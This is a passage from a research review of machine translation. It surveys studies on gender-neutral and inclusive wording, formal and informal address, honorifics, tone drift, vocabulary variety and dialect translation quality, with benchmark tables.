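| Translate, analyse, revise | 68.7% | 39.2% | 25.2% |

About one in six passages with a stated gender are about people of all genders, so a perfect system would score a little over 80%. Gemma and Qwen scored far below that because they used gender-fair forms almost everywhere, even for groups of women or of men. EuroLLM scored 81.7%, but the measure accepts any gendered noun, including a masculine one for a group of women. EuroLLM also kept writing gendered forms when the passage gave no gender, so it had barely responded to the instruction. The prompt asked the models to distinguish the two kinds of passage, and none of the three did so reliably.

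These models date from 2024 and 2025, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 defaulted to the masculine in the Chinese test, which suggests that newer models don't choose neutral wording on their own either.

### Whether "they" changes the translation

A writer who uses "they" for one person has usually chosen not to give a gender. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) tested whether systems respond to that choice, using translations into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic by 21 systems from the 2024 WMT contest. The English sentences contain short dialogues in which someone describes themselves or the other person with an adjective. One version reveals the person's gender ("'I think I'm awkward', she said"). The other doesn't, either because the speaker is referred to only as "I" or because "they" replaces "she".

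Dawkins and colleagues looked at the adjective. Spanish *arrogante* suits anyone, while *altanera* is feminine. A system can also use a phrase such as *en forma* ("in shape"), the neuter in Czech and Icelandic, or a double ending such as *musculos(o/a)*. The response is the change in the share of neutral translations when the gender is no longer known:

Δ*N* = *N*<sub>ambiguous</sub> − *N*<sub>determined</sub>

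The subtraction matters because many adjectives happen to be gender-neutral. Even when the gender was known, 39% of the Spanish translations were neutral, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic.

When the speaker was referred to only as "I" or "you", no system's neutral share changed by more than three points, and most systems wrote more masculine forms. With "they", the share rose noticeably in only five combinations of system and language, two in Icelandic, three in Czech and none in Spanish. Claude 3.5 had the largest rise, from 22% to 40% in Icelandic, mostly by adding the masculine ending in brackets, which covers only men and women. The other four rises were seven or eight points each, or about 14 of the 176 "they" sentences.

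Gender-stereotyped adverbs such as "demurely" shifted translations between masculine and feminine but barely changed the share that were neutral. Dawkins and colleagues infer that a system first selects an adjective and then assigns its gender. If so, a system will rarely produce a neutral synonym just because the gender is unknown.

FairTranslate tests English-to-French translation and includes inclusive forms, which many other tests leave out. For each of 62 occupations, it has 13 sentences in masculine, feminine and inclusive versions, which gives 806 inclusive sentences. For example, the correct translation of a sentence about a dietitian known for the care of "their" patients begins *Ce.tte diététicien.ne*. Jourdan and colleagues asked four open LLMs to translate the sentences. They used a plain request on its own and with a "moral" sentence asking for a translation free of gender bias,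 a "linguistic" sentence listing French inclusive forms, or both. They counted the outputs that contained any inclusive form.

| Model | Plain request | Moral | Linguistic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

These counts out of 806 make the models look slightly worse than they are. Five of the 13 sentences for each occupation give no cue in English, so the same source sentence appears with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive reference, and nothing in it indicates which one will be scored as correct. The count of 86 is 17% of the 496 sentences that do have a cue. The linguistic prompt also restricted inclusive forms to cases where someone "explicitly requested" them, and instructed the models to use the masculine or feminine otherwise. The researchers added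 the second instruction because the models had been making every sentence neutral, the same overreaction that Gemma and Qwen show in Glitter. But the plain and moral prompts, which had no such restriction, produced even fewer inclusive forms.

In the 246 sentences with the word "they", Gemma2 mostly wrote *ils*, the masculine plural, turning one person into several. Plurals still made up nearly half of its translations when the prompt encouraged inclusive forms. A few of the English sentences can be read as plural, but Jourdan and colleagues judge that most cannot. This error misleads readers about how many people there are, whether or not they know the pronoun *iel*.

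*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) found that DeepL and Google Translate translated singular "their" as a plural. "The firefighter finished their work" became a German sentence about several firefighters (*die Feuerwehrleute*). GPT-4o and EuroLLM did not make this mistake in the test, which used 30 such sentences in four target languages. The researchers checked the translations by hand.

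The Dutch results are stranger, because adding "their" made three of the four systems less neutral when it should have done the opposite. Most Dutch job titles apply to anyone, so without a pronoun ("The assistant finished the work") all four systems produced mostly neutral translations. With "their", the neutral share fell to 7% for DeepL, 17% for EuroLLM and zero for Google Translate, mainly because they translated "their work" as *zijn werk* ("his work") or *haar werk* ("her work"). Only GPT-4o stayed mostly neutral, at 70%. The test sentences are ambiguous, since "their work" could also be somebody else's work, but that reading doesn't justify "his" either.

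When Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every possible gender version of the sentences without a pronoun, 54% of the Dutch alternatives and 16% of the German ones were neutral, compared with 4% of the Spanish and 1% of the Greek. The model can therefore produce some neutral versions that it doesn't choose by default, but the share varies widely by language.

### New pronouns and endings

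English also has neopronouns, newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". *What about "em"?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested how three commercial services translated gendered and gender-neutral pronouns between English and five other languages, including French, German and Italian. Translations of gender-neutral pronouns often contained errors in grammar or meaning, and often lost the neutrality. The study predates the widespread use of LLMs for translation, so its results are best read as describing conventional services.

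Manuel Lardelli's paper for the 2026 GITT workshop compares how NMT systems and LLMs translate German fiction with non-binary language into Italian. It examines 12 NMT and 16 LLM translations from an experiment with 12 participants. The NMT systems used masculine and feminine forms, often switching between them for the same character from one sentence to the next. The LLMs tried neutral wording and the schwa, but they often made characters female because of other words in the text. Some of their inclusive endings also produced words that don't exist, especially in the short object pronouns placed before a verb or attached to it. An editor would still have to correct the LLM translations. With so few translations, the study can show which errors occur but not how common they are.

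In the same volume, Paolo Di Natale and colleagues study how the inclusive strategy in the source text affects translation in the opposite direction, from Italian into German.

### The argument over neutral wording

The main argument for neutral wording is that it is faithful to the source. "Pensioners are in favour" doesn't specify gender, but the Italian *i pensionati* is masculine. Defenders of the generic masculine say it includes everyone, but Pranav and colleagues cite experiments in which readers did not interpret it that way. If those readers are typical, the masculine adds information about gender that the source doesn't contain. Neutral wording avoids this and doesn't misgender anyone.

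One objection to neutral translation is that it can make women invisible. For mGeNTE, translators had to write a neutral version of every sentence, including those in Set-G. In one of these, an English speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. Two of the three German translators reduced this to *wir* ("we"), which lost the point of the sentence. The rule behind GeNTE forbids this, because neutral wording is for sources that leave gender open. Gemma and Qwen had a similar rule in their prompts but still neutralised most groups whose gender was stated. The harm can be greater for transgender people. In an example from Pranav and colleagues, using a gender star for a group of transgender women withholds recognition of them as women. All three models used gendered nouns less often in passages on LGBTQ+ topics than in others, even though both kinds stated the gender. Only about 50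 passages were on those topics, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The objection has some force even when the source doesn't specify gender, since *das Kollegium* doesn't bring women to mind. A writer who wants women to be visible can name both genders, though this leaves out non-binary people, or use the gender star, which is meant to include everyone. Because these aims differ, Savoldi and colleagues present neutral wording as one strategy among several.

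Neutral wording can also be clumsy or change the meaning. Dawkins and colleagues, who favour neutral translation, acknowledge that forcing it can make a text less coherent and less faithful. When they asked ChatGPT for a neutral Spanish word for "muscular", it suggested *fuerte*, which means "strong". One Spanish translator turned the pensioners sentence into *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour", which is a much weaker claim. The other two Spanish translators kept the claim intact, one with *las personas pensionistas* and one with *quienes reciben pensiones* ("those who receive pensions"), so a translator can reject a poor neutral solution and look for another. Automatic metrics are a poor guide here because they can give low scores to good neutral wording.

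Finally, readers may expect conventional forms. In French, the Académie française recommends the masculine as the neutral form, and even supporters of inclusive writing have not agreed on a spelling. This is a serious objection to a service that would put *iel* or a gender star into everyone's translations without asking. It is much weaker against *le persone in pensione* ("retired people"), which is ordinary Italian. The European Parliament's guidelines endorse neutral language of this kind.

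When the source leaves gender open, ordinary neutral wording is the most faithful translation if it keeps the meaning, and a system should not need special instructions to use it. A named person who uses "they" is a harder case. If an article says of a non-binary singer, "They released their first album in 2019," a German translator could write *Das erste Album erschien 2019* ("The first album came out in 2019"). This is correct and natural, but it omits the fact that the singer uses "they". The pronoun *dey* keeps that fact, but some readers will not know the word, and experiments on how readers react to such pronouns have only begun to show how much that matters.

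## Formality, honorifics and the author's style

A translator can often reword a sentence to leave someone's gender open, but there is rarely an easy way to avoid choosing between a formal and an informal "you" in a language that has both. Suppose a system translates an employee's English messages to a boss into French. It may default to *tu* throughout when the workplace expects *vous*. It may use *vous* in one message and *tu* in the next, which is wrong whichever form the boss would accept. Or it may use *tu* even though the employee asked for *vous*. A system can have any one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

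### Paired formal and informal translations

*CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test that much of the later work uses. It has 600 English test sentences for each of six target languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese and Spanish). The sentences come from online chats, telephone conversations and simulated customer-service calls, and each mentions the speaker or the person addressed. Professional translators wrote a formal translation of every sentence, edited it into an informal one with as few changes as possible, and marked the words that show formality. Each sentence has a pair of contrastive references, like those in the gender tests.

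In German, for example, "Could you provide your first name please?" is *Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?* in the formal version and *Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?* in the informal one. A program labels a system's translation formal if it contains marked words from the formal reference and none from the informal one, and informal in the opposite case. The score for formal requests is then

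matched accuracy = *F* / (*F* + *I*)

where *F* and *I* are the numbers of translations labelled formal and informal. If nobody asked for a particular formality, the same fraction shows how formal the system is by default.

Matched accuracy leaves out translations that get no label. One example is *Könnten Sie bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?*, which wrongly mixes the formal *Sie* with the informal *deinen*. Another is *Bitte den Vornamen angeben* ("Please give first name"), which avoids the choice and may be perfectly good. Matched accuracy is therefore useful for measuring a system's default formality and how well it follows a requested one, but it cannot detect inconsistency. The labels agreed with professional translators' judgements about nine times in ten, but the program missed more than a third of the formal and informal translations.

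CoCoA-MT covers only translation from English, where "you" doesn't show whether the address is formal. When a French source uses *vous* for one person, translating it as German *du* is usually a mistake, much as it is a mistake to make a doctor masculine when the source calls the doctor "she". *FAME-MT Dataset* (Wiśniewski, Rostek and Nowakowski, 2024) presents 11.2 million translations from 15 European languages into eight, which automatic classifiers labelled as formal or informal. The collection is intended mainly for training systems.

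### What systems choose by default

Before building any formality controls, Nădejde and colleagues ran 300 CoCoA-MT sentences through two unnamed commercial systems, and professional translators labelled the output. The table gives percentages for system A, then system B. The last column covers translations that mixed formal and informal forms or wrongly left out a marker of formality. The remaining translations were neutral.

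| Target language | Formal (A / B) | Informal (A / B) | Mixed or missing (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 45.7 / 49.8 | 46.0 / 39.8 | 5.4 / 6.7 |
| Spanish | 26.8 / 28.0 | 67.4 / 66.1 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| French | 68.6 / 72.7 | 24.6 / 18.6 | 6.4 / 8.2 |
| Hindi | 81.7 / 87.7 | 3.2 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 5.7 |
| Italian | 3.7 / 1.3 | 74.9 / 93.3 | 7.0 / 2.7 |
| Japanese | 29.0 / 73.8 | 42.2 / 1.7 | 24.2 / 20.0 |

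The gender tests found the same masculine default across languages, but the default level of formality varies. French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous* much as Italian speakers choose between *tu* and *Lei*, yet both systems mostly used the formal version in French and the informal one in Italian. The most likely explanation is that the training text differs between languages.

Default formality also differs between models for the same language. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat, 2022) compared two NMT models on about 100 sentences per language without specifying a formality level. One was formal in 34% of its labelled German translations and the other in 69%. In Japanese the figures were 26% and 72%.

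Whether a default is wrong depends on the situation, and many of these sentences could suit either form. The customer-service sentences are the easiest to judge, since most companies address customers formally in all six languages. The next table shows how often the labelled translations were formal. The 2022 figures are for plain NMT models that Nădejde and colleagues trained on web text. The others are for Gemma 3, Google's open LLM with 27 billion parameters, which Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested on the same benchmark in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*.

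| Target language | NMT 2022, chat and telephone | Gemma 3, chat | Gemma 3, telephone | NMT 2022, customer service | Gemma 3, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 41.0% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 15.9% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| French | 89.9% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Italian | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 29.4% |
| Hindi | 98.1% | 68.2% | 51.8% | 100% | 95.0% |
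| Japanese | 64.5% | 36.8% | 26.7% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

In customer service, Gemma 3's default level of formality is close to that of the older models, except in Italian. In chat and telephone conversations it is much less formal, so its choice of formality depends more on the kind of conversation. The Hindi NMT model, by contrast, translated almost everything formally. However, Gemma 3 used the informal form in about 70% of the labelled Italian customer-service sentences, and *vous* in most of the French chat.

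A formal default seems to harm translations of casual text. Merx and colleagues had another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, rate translations from 0 to 100 for how well they suited their audience, a score they call adaptedness. Across seven languages, the more formal Gemma's default was in chat, the worse its translations of social media posts scored (a rank correlation of −0.96). The correlation was −0.82 for telephone conversations and speech, and close to zero for customer service and news. With only seven languages, the exact values mean little, and Hindi and Japanese differ from Dutch or Spanish in more than Gemma's default formality. The near-zero correlation in news makes those other differences a less likely explanation.

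### Switching in the middle of a conversation

*DiaBLa* (Bawden, Rosset and colleagues, 2019) contains 144 written conversations between English and French speakers, each typing in their own language while an NMT system translated. The participants acted out scenes, such as one set in a lift, and judged each translation as it arrived. Inconsistent use of *tu* and *vous* was among the problems French speakers mentioned most.

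The researchers then looked at pairs of neighbouring sentences that both contained one of the pronouns. A system that translated each sentence separately switched pronouns in 58 of 134 pairs (43%), close to the rate of about 49% expected if it had picked pronouns at random in the same overall proportions. A second system, which translated each sentence together with the one before it, switched in 45 of 128 pairs (35%). Bawden and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for statistical significance. Some switches may be legitimate, because *vous* is also the plural "you".

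An LLM can take in a whole conversation, but Merx and colleagues found that more context does not always help. When they gave the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 the full paragraph around each sentence, average adaptedness fell from 74.2 to 71.8. The larger version did better when it first used the surrounding text to write itself a short instruction describing the audience and tone, and then translated the sentence. This recovered 71% of the improvement produced by instructions that a person had revised. The surrounding text therefore contained useful information about register, and the model used it much better after putting it into words.

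### Asking for a form of address

To make systems follow a formality request, Nădejde and colleagues attached a "formal" or "informal" label to the English sentence and trained their NMT models further on just 400 sentences per language (1,000 for Japanese), each translated both formally and informally. On new chat and telephone sentences, the models produced the requested formality 82% of the time on average. On customer-service sentences, which this training had not included, they satisfied 91% of formal requests but only 54% of informal ones, and just 13% of informal ones in French. Before this training, the French model had used the formal version in every labelled customer-service translation, and that default mostly overrode the instruction.

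The data soon served a contest at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation, IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation* (2022). Rippeth and colleagues entered a single model for all six of the contest's languages. Its encoder *E* turns the English sentence *x* into a set of numerical vectors. The system then adds a learned vector *v* for the requested formality before the decoder *D* writes the translation:

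translation = *D*(*E*(*x*) + *v*)

In German, the Maryland model gave the right form for 93.6% of formal requests and 77.4% of informal ones. These figures come from *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which used the same test for a simpler method. The method put five example translations into the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter LLM that had never trained on parallel text. With formal examples, 84.9% of the labelled translations were formal, and with informal examples, 85.5% were informal. Google Translate, which had no such control, was formal in 62.7%. The LLM also scored higher than the Maryland model on an automatic measure of translation quality, so controlling formality did not make the rest of the sentence worse.

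Formality was much harder to control in Korean. For IWSLT's *Formality track* (2023), the organisers supplied 400 training sentences each for Korean and Vietnamese and published results for two baseline systems. An NMT model trained by the CoCoA-MT method produced the requested formality at least 98% of the time in Vietnamese. In Korean it did so for 80.4% of informal requests and 28.5% of formal ones, an average of 54%. A model whose output didn't depend on the request would average 50%, because its formal and informal scores would add up to 100%. The other baseline, an LLM with 16 examples in its prompt, did better on Korean formality (78.3% and 97.6%), but its translations were very poor, with a BLEU score below 5.

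Newer LLMs largely use the register they are asked for, at least in the European languages. Gemma 3 averaged 95.0% on CoCoA-MT, which by then covered eight languages, when the prompt named the register. It averaged 93.1% when the prompt described the situation without mentioning formality, for example by saying that the speakers were at a professional conference.

That description was the researchers' second attempt at asking for the formal version. The first described a public online forum where two people have just met. With that prompt, the share of formal translations was 7.4% in German and about 2% in Spanish and Italian, but 72.3% in Japanese and 89.8% in Hindi. Germans do commonly call strangers *du* online, so the model was probably right and the answer key wrong. Merx and colleagues report that they changed the scenario after seeing these results, so the 93.1% somewhat overstates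 the model's performance. The score also excludes every translation without a marked word, and in Japanese it covered only 39% of the sentences.

Describing the context in the prompt can change more than the pronoun. Without a description, Gemma translated "I am glad that you agree" as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which is correct but stiff. When the prompt described a sarcastic message between two female friends, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, roughly "Oh great, so you agree after all". This version is livelier, but it adds things that are not in the English. An LLM judge that did not see the instructions rated the French translations 2.3 points lower for meaning when they were produced with instructions than without.

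Instructions can also make a small model fail to translate. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters wrote in the wrong language, or did not translate at all, in 7% of its Javanese attempts without an instruction and 45.5% with one. It often wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese. In Ukrainian, the failure rate rose from 2.6% to 16.5%. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions failed less than 0.6% of the time. Training the small model on the largest one's translations cut its failures with instructions to 4% in Javanese and zero in Ukrainian. Without such training, a user who runs a small model on a phone may well get a worse translation by asking for a polite one.

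### What honorifics encode

The formal–informal distinction fits Japanese only roughly. A speaker can be plain or polite to the listener, and can separately use respectful verbs that raise another person or humble verbs that lower the speaker. In one CoCoA-MT sentence, a request for a guest to follow the speaker to a table ends in *kite* in the informal version, *kite kudasai* in the polite one and *irashite kudasai* in the respectful one, which uses a different verb for "come". Nădejde and colleagues collected respectful versions where they applied, but their scores use only the informal and polite levels, so a system that uses only the polite form with a restaurant guest gets full marks. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a newer test of 70 items, includes honorific speech among its difficulties, but it compares whole translations, so its score does not show how many errors involve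 honorifics.

Korean also separates respect for the listener from respect for the person under discussion. In the 2023 IWSLT data, the question "Did your mom know you were throwing the party?" ends in *asyeo* in the informal version and *aseyo* in the formal one. Both verbs honour the mother, and the versions differ only in their politeness towards the listener and their word for "you". A system could get one kind of respect right and the other wrong, and a formality score based on such pairs mainly measures politeness towards the listener.

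In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five work emails into Japanese, using three different prompts for each. In the emails, an American employee writes to a Japanese supervisor to ask for an extension, decline an invitation, disagree, apologise and give thanks. A native speaker and a researcher coded the politeness devices in the 15 translations, and 50 native speakers rated the translations on seven-point scales.

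| Prompt | How the translation names people | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate" only | First names with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Also describes the sender and reader | Family names with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | Job titles, and the sender's full name | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Even with the plain prompt, the translations followed some Japanese conventions. The English emails framed 19 statements or requests from the speaker's point of view, with wording such as "Could I", and the plain translations kept that framing in none of them. But they also called a supervisor by their first name, a serious lapse in a Japanese office, which disappeared once the prompt described the reader. Both longer prompts scored higher than the plain one on perceived appropriateness, by a statistically significant margin,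 but the difference between the two was not significant. All the gains are small on a seven-point scale, and without a human translation for comparison it is hard to tell whether a score of 5.83 is good.

The raters did not see the English originals, so they could not tell when politeness changed an email's content, as it did at least once. In the English request for an extension, the employee blames a colleague's out-of-date dashboard. The version with the etiquette instructions adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Such self-blame is a normal way to soften a request in Japanese, but here the employee admits to a fault that the English doesn't mention, and a supervisor might remember that admission at the next performance review.

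### Respect that depends on the person described

In Hindi and Bengali, a writer has to decide how much respect to show even to someone they are only writing about. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi with respect and *vah chikitsak hai* without it. Bengali has a similar contrast between *tini* and *se*. English doesn't mark this distinction directly, so a translator has to choose a level of respect for everyone the text mentions.

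Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, first studied how people choose between honorific and plain forms, using the opening paragraphs of 10,000 biographical Wikipedia articles each in Hindi and Bengali. The articles used honorific forms for 77.9% of their subjects in Hindi and 86.6% in Bengali. Famous and older people received them more often, while children, villains and foreigners received them less often. The ratios in the paper imply that Hindi articles used them for about 82% of men and 68% of women, and Bengali articles for about 88% of men and 85% of women. Men were still more likely to receive them in both languages in a regression that included age, fame and other characteristics, and the effect was much stronger in Hindi. Malala Yousafzai, for example, has honorific forms in Bengali and plain ones in Hindi.

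The researchers then had six LLMs write English paragraphs about people with specified characteristics and translate them. When the paragraph included a name, GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi translations, well below the Wikipedia figure of 77.9%. The section on LLMs swaps the Wikipedia figures for Hindi and Bengali, which exaggerates this shortfall. The swap also makes the claim that LLMs overuse honorifics in Bengali less certain, since some may exceed 77.9% but not the correct 86.6%. In Hindi translations with names, GPT-4o's use of honorifics depended strongly on the subject's fame, age and whether the subject was a god. Gender and fame made less difference when the paragraph had no name.

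Even a perfect match with Wikipedia would not show that the translations are fair, because a system that copied the Hindi articles would also copy their less respectful treatment of women. The native speakers consulted did not always agree about the same people. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o assigned them, and it agreed with native speakers on 93% of a Hindi sample but only 85% of a Bengali one. Still, the design reveals a bias that counting pronouns would miss, in which a translation gets a woman's gender right but refers to her less respectfully than to a man in the same position.

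### Drift towards a neutral tone

Politeness, warmth and irritation also show in wording that no grammar rule requires. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this survives translation. They trained a separate model for each language on texts that native speakers had rated for politeness, intimacy or formality, to predict the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On the politeness scale, "This has already been debated to death" gets 0.024 and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" gets 0.465. They then scored each original and its translation and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

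Google Translate did best, with an average correlation of 0.58 across styles and language pairs. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model were close behind, and two smaller models did much worse. Results were weakest for translation into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Even an ideal translator would have scored less than 1, because the models used to measure style make errors.

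The correlation does not show whether translation narrows the range of politeness. If three messages score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for politeness and their translations score 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, the correlation is 1, although the rude message has become more polite and the polite one less so. Havaldar and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of the scores. They found few very rude or very polite translations. The standard deviation of politeness was 0.23 in Spanish, 0.20 in Japanese and 0.20 in Chinese for texts written by native speakers, and 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13 for texts translated into those languages from English.

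This looks like the same amplification that makes common words more common, applied to tone. The source texts may also contribute, because the English-speaking Wikipedia editors who wrote them may be less extreme in tone than their Japanese counterparts. Another possible contribution is that the model learned from original Japanese and is less certain about translated Japanese, since uncertainty tends to pull predictions towards the middle of the scale.

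The drift is at least partly reversible. Asking the model to preserve the style raised the correlation for politeness in Japanese from 0.39 to 0.55. The researchers' own method, which adds five texts by native speakers with a suitable tone to the prompt as examples, raised it to 0.70. Bilingual speakers preferred the resulting translations. Their preference is stronger evidence than the score alone, because the method and the score both depend on the same collection of native texts.

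In 2026, Merx and colleagues found a similar gap between meaning and tone. Without instructions, Gemma 3 and the newer Gemma 4 scored higher for meaning than for adaptedness in all five languages of the main study (French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese). For Gemma 4, the difference ranged from 3.5 points in Ukrainian to 10.9 in Indonesian, and shrank to less than one point with instructions. The scores without instructions are a little harsh on the models, because the judge scored tone against instructions the models had not seen. For example, a sentence from a fairy tale may look like plain narration out of context.

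### Sounding like somebody else

Besides tone, a writer's voice includes habits from which a reader might guess the writer's age or gender. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *"You Sound Just Like Your Father"*, trained classifiers to predict age and gender from a text, then ran them on originals and on translations by Google, DeepL and Bing. In samples from five languages, writers sounded older and more male in translation than in the original.

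A classifier like this learns which features distinguish, say, young women's reviews from older men's in text that people wrote in that language. If it labels more translations male, the translations contain more of the features it associates with men. That is a real change in the text, and it could have several causes. A masculine default would produce it directly, since *sono andato* ("I went", from a man) is about as strong a cue as Italian offers. Systems also tend to replace slang and odd spellings with standard words, and younger people use more of both, so the classifier could label a translation "older" only because it is less informal than the original.

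The classifier can also be wrong about translations in general, because it was trained on original text and translated text has its own peculiarities, whoever wrote the source. Running it on human translations of the same reviews would show how much of the shift comes from translation itself. Separating the results by the author's real gender would show whether women's texts shift more than men's. Neither test would establish that human readers think the author is an older man, which would require asking them. The measurements by Havaldar and colleagues are the nearest equivalent for LLMs, but they concern the tone of a message, not the identity of its author.

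### Fewer different words

The studies of lexical variety mentioned in the opening section don't need a classifier, because they count words. One common measure is the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so it is a fair comparison only between texts of similar length.

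Bawden and colleagues published the counts for the messages people typed in the DiaBLa conversations, their machine translations and their later human translations, so the three can be compared.

| Text | Total words | Different words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, typed by French speakers | 29,058 | 4,244 | 0.146 |
| French, human translation | 30,093 | 4,361 | 0.145 |
| French, machine translation | 28,745 | 3,698 | 0.129 |
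| English, typed by English speakers | 27,817 | 3,588 | 0.129 |
| English, human translation | 27,014 | 3,556 | 0.132 |
| English, machine translation | 27,510 | 3,141 | 0.114 |

The human translators used about as many different words as people writing spontaneously in the same language, so translation does not have to reduce the variety of vocabulary, at least in casual conversation. The NMT systems used 15% fewer different words than the human translators in French and 12% fewer in English. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the systems sometimes copied misspellings into the translation, where they count as new words, and the human translators did not. Both systems were trained on film subtitles and date from 2019 or earlier, so the size of the gap may not apply to LLMs.

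A higher count of different words is not always better, however. A system that mistakenly switches between *tu* and *vous* uses two sets of pronouns and verb endings, which raises its count.

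## Dialects as source and as target

Someone in Baghdad might use a translation service to read an Iraqi Arabic message in English, or to turn an English reply into Iraqi Arabic. The first task requires the system to understand the dialect, and the second requires the system to write it. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) tested Google's translation service on both in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*. Translating into English, it scored 47.64 BLEU from Standard Arabic and 33.38 from Iraqi Arabic. Translating from English, it scored 22.07 into Standard Arabic and 3.94 into Iraqi Arabic.

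The fall from 47.64 to 33.38 suggests that the service got the meaning of some of the Iraqi text wrong. The fall from 22.07 to 3.94 is harder to interpret, because a service that produced flawless Standard Arabic instead of Iraqi would also score close to zero. The two directions therefore need different tests.

### Scoring a dialect against its standard

To measure how much translation quality drops for a dialect, researchers need the same message in the dialect and in the standard variety. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the dialect texts were harder. *CODET* (Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos, 2023) contains such pairs for 891 varieties of 12 languages. Most of them, including those for 439 varieties from Italy and 368 from Switzerland, come from surveys in which dialectologists asked people how they would say a given sentence in their dialect.

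Many of these sentences have no human translation to score against, so the researchers used the system's own output as a stand-in. The system translates both the standard sentence and the dialect sentence into English, and a metric compares the results:

score = *M*(*T*(dialect sentence), *T*(standard sentence))

*T* is the system's translation and *M* is the metric, mainly COMET, a neural network that rates how well a translation matches a reference. A system that handles both varieties equally well should produce nearly the same English for each.

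One example comes from Alassio, a town in north-west Italy. Google Translate correctly translated the standard Italian sentence as "They stole the painting" but returned the Alassio dialect version unchanged. The metric compares that output with "They stole the painting" and rightly gives it a low score.

The method fails when the system gets the standard sentence wrong. The table shows how an NMT model translated a Central Kurdish sentence that means "In the elevator, I feel dizzy".

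| Source variety | Word for "elevator" | Model's English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | *mes'ed* | I've been spinning around in the mosque |
| Sulaymaniyah, Iraq | *mes'ed* | I've been spinning a lot in the middle of the square |
| Erbil, Iraq | *mes'ed* | I'm in a mosque |
| Mahabad, Iran | *asansor* | I'm in the middle of a roller coaster |
| Sanandaj, Iran | *asansor* | I've been spinning a lot in a roller coaster |

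All five translations are wrong. If the translation from the standard variety served as the reference, "I'm in a mosque" would get some credit for matching the word "mosque", and a correct translation about an elevator would get very little. The method measures consistency, so it also rewards consistent mistakes. Alam and colleagues had human translations for Central Kurdish and several other languages, so they did not have to rely on this method there. They had none for Italian, Swiss German or Arabic, so those scores measure how much the dialect changed the output, which reflects quality only indirectly.

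COMET normally takes the source sentence as input along with the translation. The researchers left out the source because COMET's underlying model was trained on standard text and might handle dialects poorly. In a trial with 13 Basque dialects, including the source lowered every score.

They then tested four sizes of NLLB-200. Scores were highest for varieties close to the standard. In Italy, they peaked around Tuscany, whose speech is the basis of standard Italian, and fell with distance from it. In Switzerland, they were higher in the north, nearer to Germany, than in the south. Arabic scores ranged from about 0.8 for Sfax in Tunisia to 0.9 for Riyadh, and the four lowest were for North African cities.

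Larger models scored higher but did little to narrow the gaps between dialects. On the Bengali dialects of Bangladesh, the smallest model scored 0.823 for Jessore, one of the areas where standard Bengali originated, and 0.704 for Barisal. The largest scored 0.837 and 0.727, so the gap shrank only from 0.119 to 0.110. The gap between Coastal and Congolese Swahili stayed at about 0.04. Some of the Bengali gap may come from spelling, since the annotators had no standard spelling for these dialects and wrote them by ear.

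### The gap in 2023

Kantharuban and colleagues compared three systems on translation between English and 30 varieties of seven languages. The table shows BLEU scores for some of the Arabic varieties.

| Variety | Google, into English | NLLB, into English | Google, from English | NLLB, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 47.64 | 43.71 | 22.07 | 14.64 |
| Omani | 46.78 | 45.07 | 19.77 | 13.68 |
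| Egyptian | 36.44 | 39.06 | 4.81 | 3.12 |
| Iraqi | 33.38 | 37.37 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Moroccan | 19.69 | 34.99 | 2.91 | 2.08 |
| Tunisian | 17.29 | 30.70 | 2.08 | 1.35 |

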